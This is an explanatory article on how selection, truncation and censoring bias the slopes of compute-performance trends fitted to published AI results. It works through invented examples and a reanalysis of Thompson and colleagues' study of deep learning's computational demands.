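# Selection and censoring bias in compute-performance trends fitted from published results

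## What is a compute-performance trend, and how is one fitted from published results?

A compute-performance trend is a line or curve that relates the amount of computation used to train an AI model to how well the model performs. Forecasters use such trends to estimate what a model trained with ten or a thousand times more computation could do, or how much computation a given level of performance would take. Often they gather scores from papers, leaderboards and company reports rather than training models themselves. They then pair each score with a figure for the model's training compute and fit a line or curve to the points.

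Those points are not a random sample, because labs keep some results private, publish others without the compute figure, and have not yet carried out the largest training runs. Selection occurs when a result's chance of appearing in the data depends on its compute or its score, and censoring occurs when an analyst knows that a case exists but not its value, only that it lies beyond some limit. Either can make the fitted line's slope wrong as well as less certain, and an error in the slope causes larger errors the further the line is extended.

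Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many papers do not report it, so analysts estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, demonstrates two methods on Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The first uses chip time. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, at about 40% utilisation, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The second multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, here 70 billion) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trained on, here 2 trillion), which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the 6: for each token, running the model takes about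 two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more. The two estimates differ by 9%, which is small when the training compute of models in a dataset differs by factors of thousands.

Performance can be measured on a benchmark, a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule that lets anyone compare models from different teams. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a model has to name what each picture shows, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Language models also have a loss, which measures how badly they predict text and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict every next token with certainty. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues,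 2022) identifies this irreducible loss with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. Benchmark error rates can also have a floor. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) gives the example of mislabelled test items, where a perfect model's correct answers would be marked wrong.

### The power law and how to read its slope

The usual regression puts both quantities on logarithmic scales:

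log10(error) = a − b · log10(compute)

In the fitted line log₁₀(error) = a − b × log₁₀(compute), a sets the height and b the steepness. Undoing the logarithms gives a power law, error = 10^a × compute^(−b), so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b). If b is 0.10, that factor is 0.79, and ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the errors.

To halve the error, compute must grow by a factor k such that k^(−b) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/b). If b = 0.10, k is 2^10, or about 1,000. If b = 0.08, roughly the ImageNet slope in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues), k is 2^12.5, or about 5,800.

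| Slope b | Fall in error per tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve the error | Compute needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000× | 10^10 × |
| 0.09 | 19% | about 2,200× | 1.3 × 10^11 × |
| 0.08 | 17% | about 5,800× | 3.2 × 10^12 × |
| 0.07 | 15% | about 20,000× | 1.9 × 10^14 × |

The compute needed to reach a given error rate depends on an exponent with b in the denominator, so a small mistake in b can change the estimate greatly. If two trends start at 10% error, one with b = 0.10 and the other with b = 0.08, a thousandfold increase in compute brings them to 5.0% and 5.8%. Ordinary scatter between models can easily hide a gap like that. But the compute needed to get from 10% error to 1% differs between the two trends by a factor of about 300. The same bias is therefore fairly harmless when predicting how well a somewhat larger model will do,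 but ruinous when predicting when, or at what cost, models will reach a distant target. Adding more papers of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around b without reducing any bias in it.

The straight line is itself an approximation, because of the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the fuller form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible part of the error, or floor, and only the excess above it follows a straight line on log-log axes. Suppose the floor is 2 percentage points and the excess falls from 20 points to 10 over a thousandfold increase in compute, a true exponent of 0.10. Total error then falls from 22% to 12%, and an analyst who ignores the floor gets a slope of 0.088, then 0.078 over the next thousandfold increase. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) reports the same effect in a simple imaging problem, where the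 fitted exponents are smaller for raw error than for error with the floor subtracted. This makes missing data harder to detect, because a line that flattens at the high-compute end might reflect either a real floor or good large models missing from the dataset.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted language-model loss against compute without a floor and got an exponent of 0.050. Taken literally, this means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

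### Controlled experiments and pooled datasets

There are two ways to get the points. In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains a whole series of models, varies the compute, and keeps the method fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little training. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the fits to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model called Gopher, used the same compute, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

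Fits of this kind can extrapolate well. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP and then predicted the loss of five more models trained with up to 113 times that compute. The largest error was 0.66%.

These experiments also cost money, and the cost depends on the size of the models. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports more than 450 runs on small models that took about 3,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at the paper's assumed price of $2 an hour, though its own total is nearer $10,000. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $6 million at the same price. Their resulting prediction was within 0.47% for a model of 25 billion parameters. A single state-of-the-art training run often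 takes more than 10^25 FLOP, so nobody trains a grid of hundreds of models at that scale.

A scaling curve can be fitted with less compute than a full grid of runs requires. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) simulated training by replaying existing grids of runs and letting an algorithm choose each next run. The resulting fit came close to the full-grid fit with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. In one illustration, they fitted the curve to two different subsets of four points from the same 14 observations. One subset nearly reproduced the fit to all 14 and the other visibly departed from it, a difference due only to which points were selected.

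Most controlled studies train only small models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Researchers have not agreed on how far beyond the data a fit stays accurate. The results of controlled studies can also be wrong. Kaplan's team concluded that a tenfold larger compute budget should go mostly into a bigger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow equally. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate decay schedule in the earlier runs. Researchers could find this mistake because there was a record of every run and its setup.

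A pooled dataset uses models that other people have already trained, so the analyst pays nothing for training. The analyst searches for papers and leaderboards that report a given benchmark, records each model's score, estimates its training compute by one of the methods above, takes logarithms and runs the regression. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argue for this kind of data in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They point out that most researchers cannot afford to build scaling laws from scratch, and that developers typically release an open model in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Pooling about 100 public models gave them many more points and a much wider range of compute than any one family covers.

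Pooled published results appeal to forecasters for reasons beyond their lower cost. A controlled experiment covers only the methods its own team chose to implement, while pooled results can also show what the rest of the field invented in the meantime. They also cover years of history and extend towards the largest models, which are the starting point for forecasts.

An analyst who uses published results gives up control over the design, so nobody has spread the models evenly over compute or held the method constant. The analyst can also use only models with both a score and a compute figure, and there may be few of them. Epoch AI has compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembled 62 well-known systems to relate training compute to the length of task an AI agent can complete, but only seven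 had both measurements.

### Three things a pooled line might estimate

In a controlled experiment, the slope shows how the performance of one team's method changes with more compute. An analyst who fits a line to pooled results has to decide what the line is meant to represent, and this choice is not always stated in published trends.

A compute-performance trend can describe how a fixed method's performance changes with compute. Ruan and colleagues write this as log(error) ≈ β_f · log(compute) + α_f, where f is a model family, meaning one recipe trained at several sizes, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family can have its own slope β_f and intercept α_f. A lab needs this slope to predict how its current recipe would perform with ten times the compute.

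An ordinary regression through all the points instead estimates how the average published model improves as compute rises. That average mixes the returns to compute with the better methods that arrived while compute was growing. In an invented example, every method has a true slope of 0.05, and the later models use 1,000 times the compute of the earlier ones, with methods that need only a tenth of the compute for the same error. The later models then perform as if they had 10,000 times the compute, and a line through both groups has a slope of 0.067. Halving the error takes about 33,000 times the compute on that line and about a million times with any fixed method. The smaller figure holds only if methods keep improving in step with compute, as they did in the data.

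Analysts can try to separate the effect of compute from other influences by adding terms to the regression. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) added terms for release period and developer in a study of 809 language models. For a given period and developer, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%.

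The frontier, the best performance at each level of compute, is a third quantity, and it can move when neither of the others does. In the invented example, the better methods lower the frontier's error by 11% at any given compute, with no change in how any one method scales. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated frontiers from thousands of models. Because single freak results are common in such data, they did not use the very best score. They fitted the score that 98% of models at a given compute fall below. At 10^24 FLOP this came to 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. They also fitted the curve on one period's models and checked it on the next period's: on four of six benchmarks it held up well, while in mathematics it kept rising. (Epoch AI's database uses "frontier model" differently, for a model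 among the top five by training compute when it came out, whatever its score.)

The effect of a missing result depends on whether the analyst is fitting the average trend or the frontier. If a developer never writes up a large model that turned out mediocre, large models look better on average than they are, and the average trend comes out too steep. The frontier doesn't change, because the model was nowhere near it. If a lab instead keeps private the best model at its level of compute, the frontier at that level looks worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues warn that if their data underrepresent a family of models that does consistently better, the true boundary lies above their estimate. Losing one model would barely change an average over several hundred, unless that model sat at the far end of the compute range, where a single point can shift the whole line.

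Small models can also be missing from the data. When a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI preferentially records the version that used the most compute. This matters little for tracking the best large models, but estimating the slope of performance against compute for a fixed method requires at least two sizes from the same family, and the data may include only one.

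## Which missing results change the slope?

A lab may train a model and never report it. If the unreported runs all lie beyond some limit, such as a certain score, statisticians call the sample truncated, and nobody can tell from the data how many runs are missing. A lab may instead publish a model's score but not its training compute. Compute is then a missing covariate (an input variable in the regression), and the analyst usually leaves the model out. In censoring, strictly defined, the analyst knows the model exists but has only a limit for its value, as when its score falls outside the range in which a test is reliable. People often call truncation "censoring" too.

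An analyst with a list of models that lack compute figures can count them and look at their scores. A truncated sample comes with no such list, so an analyst can't estimate from the data alone how likely a result was to go missing. In both cases, the effect on the fitted line depends on where the missing points would have been, not on why they are missing.

### Fifteen invented models

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, running from 0 to 4, so that each step is a tenfold increase. At each of the five levels there are three models, with performance

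y = x + u

where u is −1, 0 or 1. So every level of compute has one disappointing model, one typical one and one good one. A least-squares line through all fifteen has a slope of exactly 1, which means that ten times the compute buys one unit of performance. For any other slope, the compute needed for one more unit is 10^(1/slope).

| Models in the data | Number | Slope | Compute for one more unit | Slope of the frontier |
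|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15 | 1.00 | 10× | 1.00 |
| None at x = 4 | 12 | 1.00 | 10× | 1.00 |
| None with x at least 3 and y at least 4 | 12 | 0.80 | 18× | 0.50 |
| None with u = −1 at x of 3 or more | 13 | 1.14 | 7.5× | 1.00 |
| Only those with y at least 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 28× | 1.00 |

Two of these datasets are missing three models each. Losing the three largest models doesn't change the slope, but losing the three best-performing ones, at (3, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 5), reduces it by a fifth. The number of missing results is therefore a poor predictor of how much the slope changes.

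The last column is the slope of a line through the best remaining model at each level of compute. Hiding the best large models flattens this line much more than it flattens the average trend. The slope falls to 0.50, so one more unit of performance seems to take 100 times the compute. Hiding failures doesn't change this line's slope, and in this example neither does requiring a minimum score, even though that removes all the smallest models.

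Suppose the analyst extends the line to estimate the compute needed for a performance of 6. The true trend reaches that level at x = 6, a hundred times the compute of the largest models. With the best large models missing, the fitted line reaches it at x = 7.3, so the estimate is about 21 times too high. With the large failures missing, the fitted line reaches it at x = 5.3, so the estimate is too low by a factor of between four and five.

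The dataset with a minimum score has the flattest line, but its estimate of the compute needed to reach a performance of 6 is only about 12 times too high. The line starts higher because the few small models that met the minimum were unusually good. This partly offsets the shallow slope at a performance of 6, but the overestimate grows at higher targets.

### Why the slope moves

Write the true relationship as

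y = a + bx + u

where a is the height of the trend, b its slope and u the distance of a particular model above or below it. (Here y is performance, so b is positive and the line rises.) Ordinary regression recovers b if u averages zero at every level of compute. Among the results that make it into the data, the average of y at a given x is

E[y | x, selected] = a + bx + E[u | x, selected]

The last term is the average of u among the surviving models with that much compute. If it is zero everywhere, selection doesn't bias the fitted line. If it has the same non-zero value everywhere, it shifts the whole line up or down without changing the slope. The slope is biased when the term changes with x, because a regression on compute can't separate a change in a + bx from a change in the average of u.

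With least squares, the fitted slope equals exactly b plus the slope of a regression of u on x among the surviving models. When the best large models are missing from the example, the average of u at the five levels of compute is 0, 0, 0, −½ and −1. The regression of u on x then has a slope of −0.20, which lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 0.80. When the large failures are missing, the averages are 0, 0, 0, ½ and ½, and the fitted slope rises by 0.14. With a minimum score of 2, no model survives at x = 0, and the averages from x = 1 upwards are 1, ½, 0 and 0. These also fall as compute rises, although the missing models are poor small ones rather than good large ones.

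Suppose developers leave their disappointing models unpublished at every scale, so that the u = −1 model is missing from all five levels. The survivors average ½ at each level, so the fitted line is half a unit too high, but its slope is still exactly 1. The trend overstates how good a typical model is at a given compute but still gets the returns to compute right. If failures are missing only among the small models, at x = 0 and x = 1, the slope falls to 0.86, and another unit of performance appears to take 15 times the compute instead of 10. It is at least plausible that small failures go unpublished more often, since a poor result from a cheap run interests few people and an expensive run is harder to hide. The direction of the error in the slope therefore depends on the scale at which failures go unpublished more often.

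An analyst cannot tell from the fitted line's residuals, the distances of the observed points from that line, whether missing results have biased the slope. Least squares always makes the residuals average zero and have no linear relationship with x, whatever the missing models looked like. The bias depends on the observed points' distances from the true line, which nobody observes.

The mechanism is an old one in social statistics. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) explains it with a plot of income against education. In the 1970s, the US government ran income-support experiments that sampled only families below a specified income, and researchers later used the data for other questions. Suppose an analyst uses only people earning less than $15,000 to estimate how education affects income. Nearly everyone with little schooling falls under the limit, but the highly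 educated people who do are mostly those who earn unusually little for their education. The fitted slope is therefore too shallow, and education appears to raise income less than it does.

Winship and Mare call a sharp cut like this explicit selection, as distinct from incidental selection, where the outcome changes only the probability that a case is missing. Published AI results mostly look like incidental selection, because a strong score makes a paper more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and some weak scores are published too. Both kinds of selection produce biases of a similar form. With a single explanatory variable, a ceiling on the outcome biases the slope towards zero, but in general selection can bias an estimate in either direction.

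### How quickly a ceiling bites

The invented models have only three possible values of u, which makes the arithmetic easy and the results lumpy. Suppose instead that u follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and that every result with y above a limit c is absent. A model with compute x then survives only if u is below c − a − bx. Measure that gap in standard deviations:

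z = (c − a − bx) / σ

When z is large, the trend line is still far below the limit. As compute grows the trend approaches the limit and z falls. The average of u among the survivors is

E[u | x, selected] = −σ · φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z, which is also the share of models that survive.

Differentiating with respect to x gives b · [1 − λ(z + λ)], where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z). This is the slope an analyst would see near a given level of compute.

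| z | Share of models surviving | Average u of survivors | Apparent slope at that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | −0.06σ | 0.89b |
| 1 | 84% | −0.29σ | 0.63b |
| 0 | 50% | −0.80σ | 0.36b |
| −1 | 16% | −1.53σ | 0.20b |

At z = 2, hardly any models are missing, and the average of those that remain is almost the same as the average of all models at that level of compute. At z = 0, the trend has reached the ceiling, half the models at that level of compute are missing, and a further tenfold increase in compute appears to improve performance by only 36% of the true amount. A line fitted over the whole range averages over these regions, so its slope may come mostly from small models that the ceiling doesn't affect. The bias in the slope depends on how much of the data lies close to the ceiling.

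The surviving points also form a curve that follows the true line at low compute and levels off as it approaches c, much as it would near a real plateau.

Data on AI agents has a limit of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a warning, added in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks then in use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software market, fits a straight line to the logarithm of these horizons against release date. Following METR's fitting rule, it leaves out models above 16 hours, including the one with the largest reported estimate, 17.4 hours. The algebra is the same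 as when compute is on the horizontal axis, because whether a model enters the fit still depends on its y value.

The omission is reasonable, because including an unreliable number would cause problems too. Leaving one high value off the end of a series that goes back to 2023 probably has little effect on the estimated doubling time, which *The Customer Is the Builder* puts at 129 days, with an interval from 102 to 154. But if the rule were still in use once typical new models passed 16 hours, only new models that fell below the trend could enter the fit, and the rule would make progress seem to slow.

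Adding harder items to a test raises c, which raises z for every model and shrinks the bias. METR has done this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original set.

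An analyst who has to keep the old limit can still do better than deleting the models above it. A measurement that supports nothing more precise than "above 16 hours" is a censored value, and it contains information. In the fifteen-model example, suppose the analyst knows that the three best large models scored "4 or more" and enters each as 4. Only one value is then wrong, the 5 at x = 4, and the slope is 0.93, compared with 0.80 when all three are deleted. One more unit of performance seems to take 12 times the compute instead of 18 times. Entering the limit as the score still leaves a bias, as Winship and Mare point out, because the true values exceed the limit by more as x rises. Tobit models, which are built for censored data, treat such a value as "at least 4" rather than exactly 4.

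### What the top-right corner holds

Top-right censoring means that high-compute, high-performance results are missing from a plot of performance against compute. Despite the name, it is usually truncation, because labs seldom disclose how many of their best large models they have withheld. In the example, the dataset with a slope of 0.80 is missing these results.

Where successful high-compute models appear on a plot depends on its vertical axis. Thompson and colleagues plot error against computation, both on logarithmic scales, so better models sit lower and the line slopes down. In the 2020 version of their paper, the slope for ImageNet is −0.11. The successful high-compute models are at the bottom right of such a plot, while the top right holds models that used a lot of compute and still made many errors.

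If we plot error, defined as −y, for the fifteen models, the true slope is −1. When the large models that performed badly (top right) are missing, the fitted slope is −1.14, and compute looks more productive than it is. When the large models that performed well (bottom right) are missing, the fitted slope is −0.80, and compute looks less productive than it is. The rule "missing top-right results flatten the trend" therefore holds for a performance plot but is backwards for an error plot. Describing the missing models as "large and good" or "large and bad", instead of by their position on the plot, avoids this mistake.

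Upper and lower cut-offs on performance are also easy to confuse, because both flatten the trend. An upper limit on performance removes good large models, while an upper limit on error removes models that did badly, most of which are small. In the example, keeping only models with performance of at least 2 gives a slope of 0.69, and so does keeping only those with performance of at most 2, because each dataset is the other rotated 180 degrees. The place to look for the missing models is the private work of the best-funded labs if the limit is on performance, and abandoned small experiments if it is on error.

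A minimum standard can almost completely hide a strong relationship. Winship and Mare describe research on whether scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, predict graduation. Studies of students within colleges found that the scores predicted little. But those students had already applied, been admitted and enrolled, and each step depended partly on characteristics the researchers could not see. When Manski and Wise modelled these steps together with graduation, they found that SAT scores were a strong predictor. A likely explanation is that students admitted with low scores had other strengths. A small model that appears in a leading journal or on a leaderboard has probably passed a similar filter, because it needed a better idea to make up for having little compute.

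### When only compute decides

Removing every model at x = 4 left the slope at 1 because it removed good, typical and disappointing models alike. The average u is still zero at each remaining level. A dataset that lacks very large models because nobody could afford to train one may therefore still give an unbiased slope.

The estimated slope will be less certain. Its precision depends on how widely the points spread along the horizontal axis, and points near the ends of the range contribute more to that spread than points near the middle. In the example, losing a fifth of the models cuts the spread (the sum of squared distances from the average x) from 30 to 15, which increases the standard error by about 40%.

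The shape of the curve also matters. Winship and Mare explain that if a sample leaves out highly educated people, the estimated effect of education on income for everyone else is unbiased provided that the effect is constant and linear throughout its range. Suppose that average performance follows y = x − 0.1x², so that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance less than the one before. A straight line fitted to x = 0 through 4 has a slope of 0.6. Leaving out the models at x = 4, whatever their u, raises the slope to 0.7, so one more unit of performance appears to take 27 times the compute instead of 46.

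The error here comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The line's slope is an average over the range the data cover, so it changes with that range. An analyst who fitted the quadratic curve would recover the same relationship from either dataset, apart from noise. In practice, the analyst has to guess the form from existing models and cannot detect a bend that starts beyond the largest of them.

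It is also hard for compute alone to determine which results are missing. Money limits the size of training runs, but labs choose which methods to fund. If they give large budgets only to ideas that have already done well in small tests, the large models have better methods than the small ones, and u rises with x even if nobody suppresses a result. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) works out the consequences for estimates of how fast methods improve.

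### Models with a score but no compute figure

Missing compute figures can prevent researchers from analysing a trend at all. Thompson and colleagues found too few papers with computational details to analyse trends for two small-image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for one speech-recognition test.

Where enough papers do give details, the same rule as before determines whether dropping the models without them biases the slope. If labs stop disclosing compute for all their largest models, whatever their scores, the cut is on x and is harmless. If they disclose compute for ordinary large models but keep it secret for the best ones, perhaps because the figure would help competitors, the fitted slope is again 0.80, even though every score is public.

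*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which estimates how much machine-learning research depends on computing, suggests that authors may report compute more often when a paper used a lot of it or when its performance is at the cutting edge, and expects the resulting bias to be small. More reporting from compute-heavy papers leaves fewer small models in the data but doesn't change the slope if the line has the right form. More reporting from cutting-edge papers is riskier, and its effect depends on what "cutting edge" means. If it means a high absolute score, small models appear mainly when they are unusually good, and the trend flattens as it does with a minimum score. If it means a high score for the compute used, and the preference is equally strong at every scale, only the height of the line changes.

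Researchers can partly test for selective reporting. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which compiles results on AI methods in science, uses 1,122 cases to test whether a numerical cost figure is more often present when the AI method beat the alternative than when it matched it or did worse. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the two properties were unrelated, gives a p-value of 0.814, which is no evidence of a connection. The paper concludes that its cases with cost figures are unlikely to be biased in this respect, but that other reporting biases remain possible.

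A result like that is weaker reassurance for a compute trend than it seems, because the test compares reporting rates across all cases at once, while the slope depends on what happens at each level of compute. In the fifteen-model example, nine models are successful, meaning that their performance is at least 2, and six are not. If the compute figures are hidden for the three best large models and for the disappointing models at x = 0 and x = 1, one third of each group lacks a figure, and a chi-squared test finds no association at all. But the slope through the ten remaining models is 0.62, lower than in any row of the table, so one more unit of performance seems to take about 42 times the compute.

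The score can also be missing. METR warns readers against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. It gives limited capacity as one reason for gaps, and says it tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. If a shortage of staff time determines which models wait, the gaps should have little effect on the slope. If models that seem stronger than expected are evaluated first, the available scores overstate the average, and they distort the slope if that preference is stronger at one end of the compute range than at the other.

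An analyst can estimate a model's compute from its hardware, training time or size instead of dropping the model. The estimate introduces error in x, and random errors in x pull the fitted slope towards zero, more so when the dataset covers a narrower range of compute. For the fifteen models, which span four orders of magnitude, estimates that are typically off by a factor of two would lower the expected slope from 1 to about 0.96. Among models spread evenly over a single order of magnitude, the same errors would roughly halve it. In a dataset with a wide range, a rough estimate is therefore usually better than dropping the model, as long as it isn't derived from the model's score. An estimate read off the existing trend line puts the new point on that line by construction, so the point appears to support the slope but adds no evidence for it.

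## What did the study of 1,527 deep learning papers find, and why was it disputed?

The ImageNet slope of about 0.08 comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which Neil Thompson of MIT wrote with Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso. They posted a first version in July 2020, based on 1,058 papers, and a revision in 2022, based on 1,527. Both versions conclude that deep learning's demand for computation is making progress along current lines unsustainable. Because the team measured the same slopes in both versions, anyone can check how far the slopes moved.

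### From 1,527 papers to 148 data points

For the revision, Thompson and colleagues searched for papers on twelve tasks, each with a standard benchmark, and read them by hand to find a score and any information they could use to estimate compute. They used two measures of compute. Hardware burden is estimated from chip time. Network operations is the number of operations in one pass through the network multiplied by the number of passes, summed over pre-training, training and fine-tuning. Most papers gave too little information to calculate either.

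| Benchmark | Models found | With hardware figures | With operation counts | With both | Share with any compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming what a photo shows) | 208 | 36 | 80 | 11 | 50% |
| MS COCO (locating objects in a photo) | 116 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 17% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions about a text) | 41 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in a text) | 54 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
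| WMT 2014 (translation, two language pairs) | 97 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Six other tasks | 269 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Total | 785 | 114 | 91 | 11 | 25% |

Of the 785 models, 194 had a compute figure of some kind. The regressions exclude the translation models, because their compute varied too little to give a reliable slope, and the six other tasks, because they had too few usable models. That leaves 148 observations, 104 of them from ImageNet. Descriptions of the study mention 1,527 papers, but that is the number the team read, and it is a poor guide to how much data each trend line was fitted to.

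It is unknown whether the unused three quarters would have fallen on the same lines. The operation counts, nearly all of which are for ImageNet models, may be a biased sample, because researchers who report one are often advertising an efficient network. If that was common here, the small models in the sample perform better for their compute than small models in general, which flattens the slope as a minimum score does.

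The team also used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so that error rates would be precise. This excluded generative language models, and therefore some of the largest training runs of the period.

### The 68 extra hardware figures

The data table lists 36 ImageNet models with hardware figures, but the regression of ImageNet error on hardware burden has 104 observations. According to an appendix, Thompson and colleagues estimated hardware burden for the models that had only an operation count, using a line fitted to the ImageNet models that had both measures. Besides the 36 models with hardware figures, 80 have operation counts, and 11 appear in both groups. That makes 105 models, one more than the regression includes. COCO has 13 models with one measure and 7 with the other, which matches the 20 observations in its regression. No COCO model has both measures, so the team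 used the line fitted to ImageNet.

Filling in missing values from a good proxy is reasonable, and the two measures were closely related, with an R² of 0.84 (the share of the variation in one that the line accounts for). But about two thirds of the points in the second regression are points from the first with the horizontal axis relabelled, so agreement between the two ImageNet estimates is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

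The conversion also adds uncertainty that the published interval does not include. It was fitted to the only eleven models that had both measures, with an R² of 0.84, so the standard error of its slope is about 15% of the slope. For the converted models, this uncertainty carries over in full to the slope of error against hardware burden, which has a published standard error of about 6%.

### What the ImageNet regression found

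Thompson and colleagues fit the usual power law, but they define performance as 1/error and report 1/b, the inverse of the slope. Compute grows as performance raised to this power, so a larger exponent means a flatter slope. With an exponent of 12, halving the error takes 2^12 (4,096) times as much compute.

The ImageNet slope fell from 0.11 in 2020, based on 51 models, to 0.082 in the 2022 revision, based on 80 models, which raised the exponent from about 9 to about 12. The revision gives this exponent as 12.1 in its regression table but 12.5 in its text, because the second figure comes from rounding the slope to 0.08 before inverting it. Halving the error takes about 4,400 times as much compute with an exponent of 12.1, and about 5,800 times as much with 12.5.

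In statistical theory, the typical error of a fitted model falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Deep networks tend to have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow fourfold as well. Training compute rises with the product of the two, so it grows sixteenfold, or with the fourth power of performance. Thompson's team took the gap between this exponent of 4 and their own higher estimates as a sign that much better methods might be possible. Part of the gap may instead come from selection, noisy compute figures or anything else that flattens the fitted slope, which raises the estimated exponent.

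The revision also adds the year of publication to the regression as a rough proxy for better methods. The slope drops to 0.065 and the exponent rises to 15.5, so with methods held constant, halving the error would take about 46,000 times the compute. Three years of better methods reduce error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Two other checks, a regression on the most efficient tenth of models and an exponential curve in place of the power law, also showed a strong dependence on compute.

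Compute accounted for 43% of the variance in (log) ImageNet error in the 2020 version and 71% in the 2022 revision. The models in the revision were spread a little more widely over compute, but most of the rise came from the points lying closer to the line. The typical residual fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on the log scale, or from about 26% of the error rate to about 12%. A tighter fit does not rule out selection bias, and selection can itself tighten the fit. A line through all fifteen invented models has an R² of 0.75. Leaving out the large failures raises R² to 0.82 but makes the slope wrong by 14%.

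### How stable were the slopes?

| Benchmark and compute measure | Exponent, 2020 | Models, 2020 | Exponent, 2022 (95% interval) | Models, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations | 9 | 51 | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) | 80 |
| ImageNet, hardware | 14 | 13 | 10.8 (9.5 to 12.3) | 104 |
| MS COCO, hardware | about 50 | 33 | 16.0 (13.0 to 21.3) | 20 |
| SQuAD 1.1, hardware | 7.7 | 16 | 10.5 (8.3 to 14.3) | 12 |
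| CoNLL 2003, hardware | about 50 | 13 | 37.2 (20.4 to 200) | 12 |
| WMT 2014 English to French, hardware | about 50 | 13 | none given | – |

The ImageNet result holds up reasonably well, since the new estimate of the operations exponent falls within the 2020 interval of 7 to 13.9. However, the two versions measure operations differently. The 2020 regression used the operations in a single pass through the network, regardless of how long it was trained, so the famous ninth power did not relate error to training compute. The 2022 regression used the total over all of training.

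That change alone could have moved the exponent from 9 to 12. If bigger networks also train for more passes, total compute grows faster than compute per pass, so the same fall in error spans more orders of magnitude of compute. The exponent would rise to 12 if total compute grew as the 1.33 power of compute per pass.

However, when Thompson and colleagues compare the field with individual model families in the revision, they give the field's exponent as 12.2 and say that they measure compute per pass, because the other papers don't report enough to do more. If that is a per-pass figure, the old measure gives 12.2 on the new data and gave 9 on the old data, so the new data caused the increase. But 1/0.082 also rounds to 12.2, so the figure may simply be the total-compute estimate carried over, in which case it isn't evidence about the effect of the definition.

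The estimate for object detection was much less stable. The paper gives no interval for the 2020 exponent on COCO, but its test statistics imply one from about 30 to over 100. The upper end of the 2022 interval is 21. The sampling error measured in a regression can't account for a change that large.

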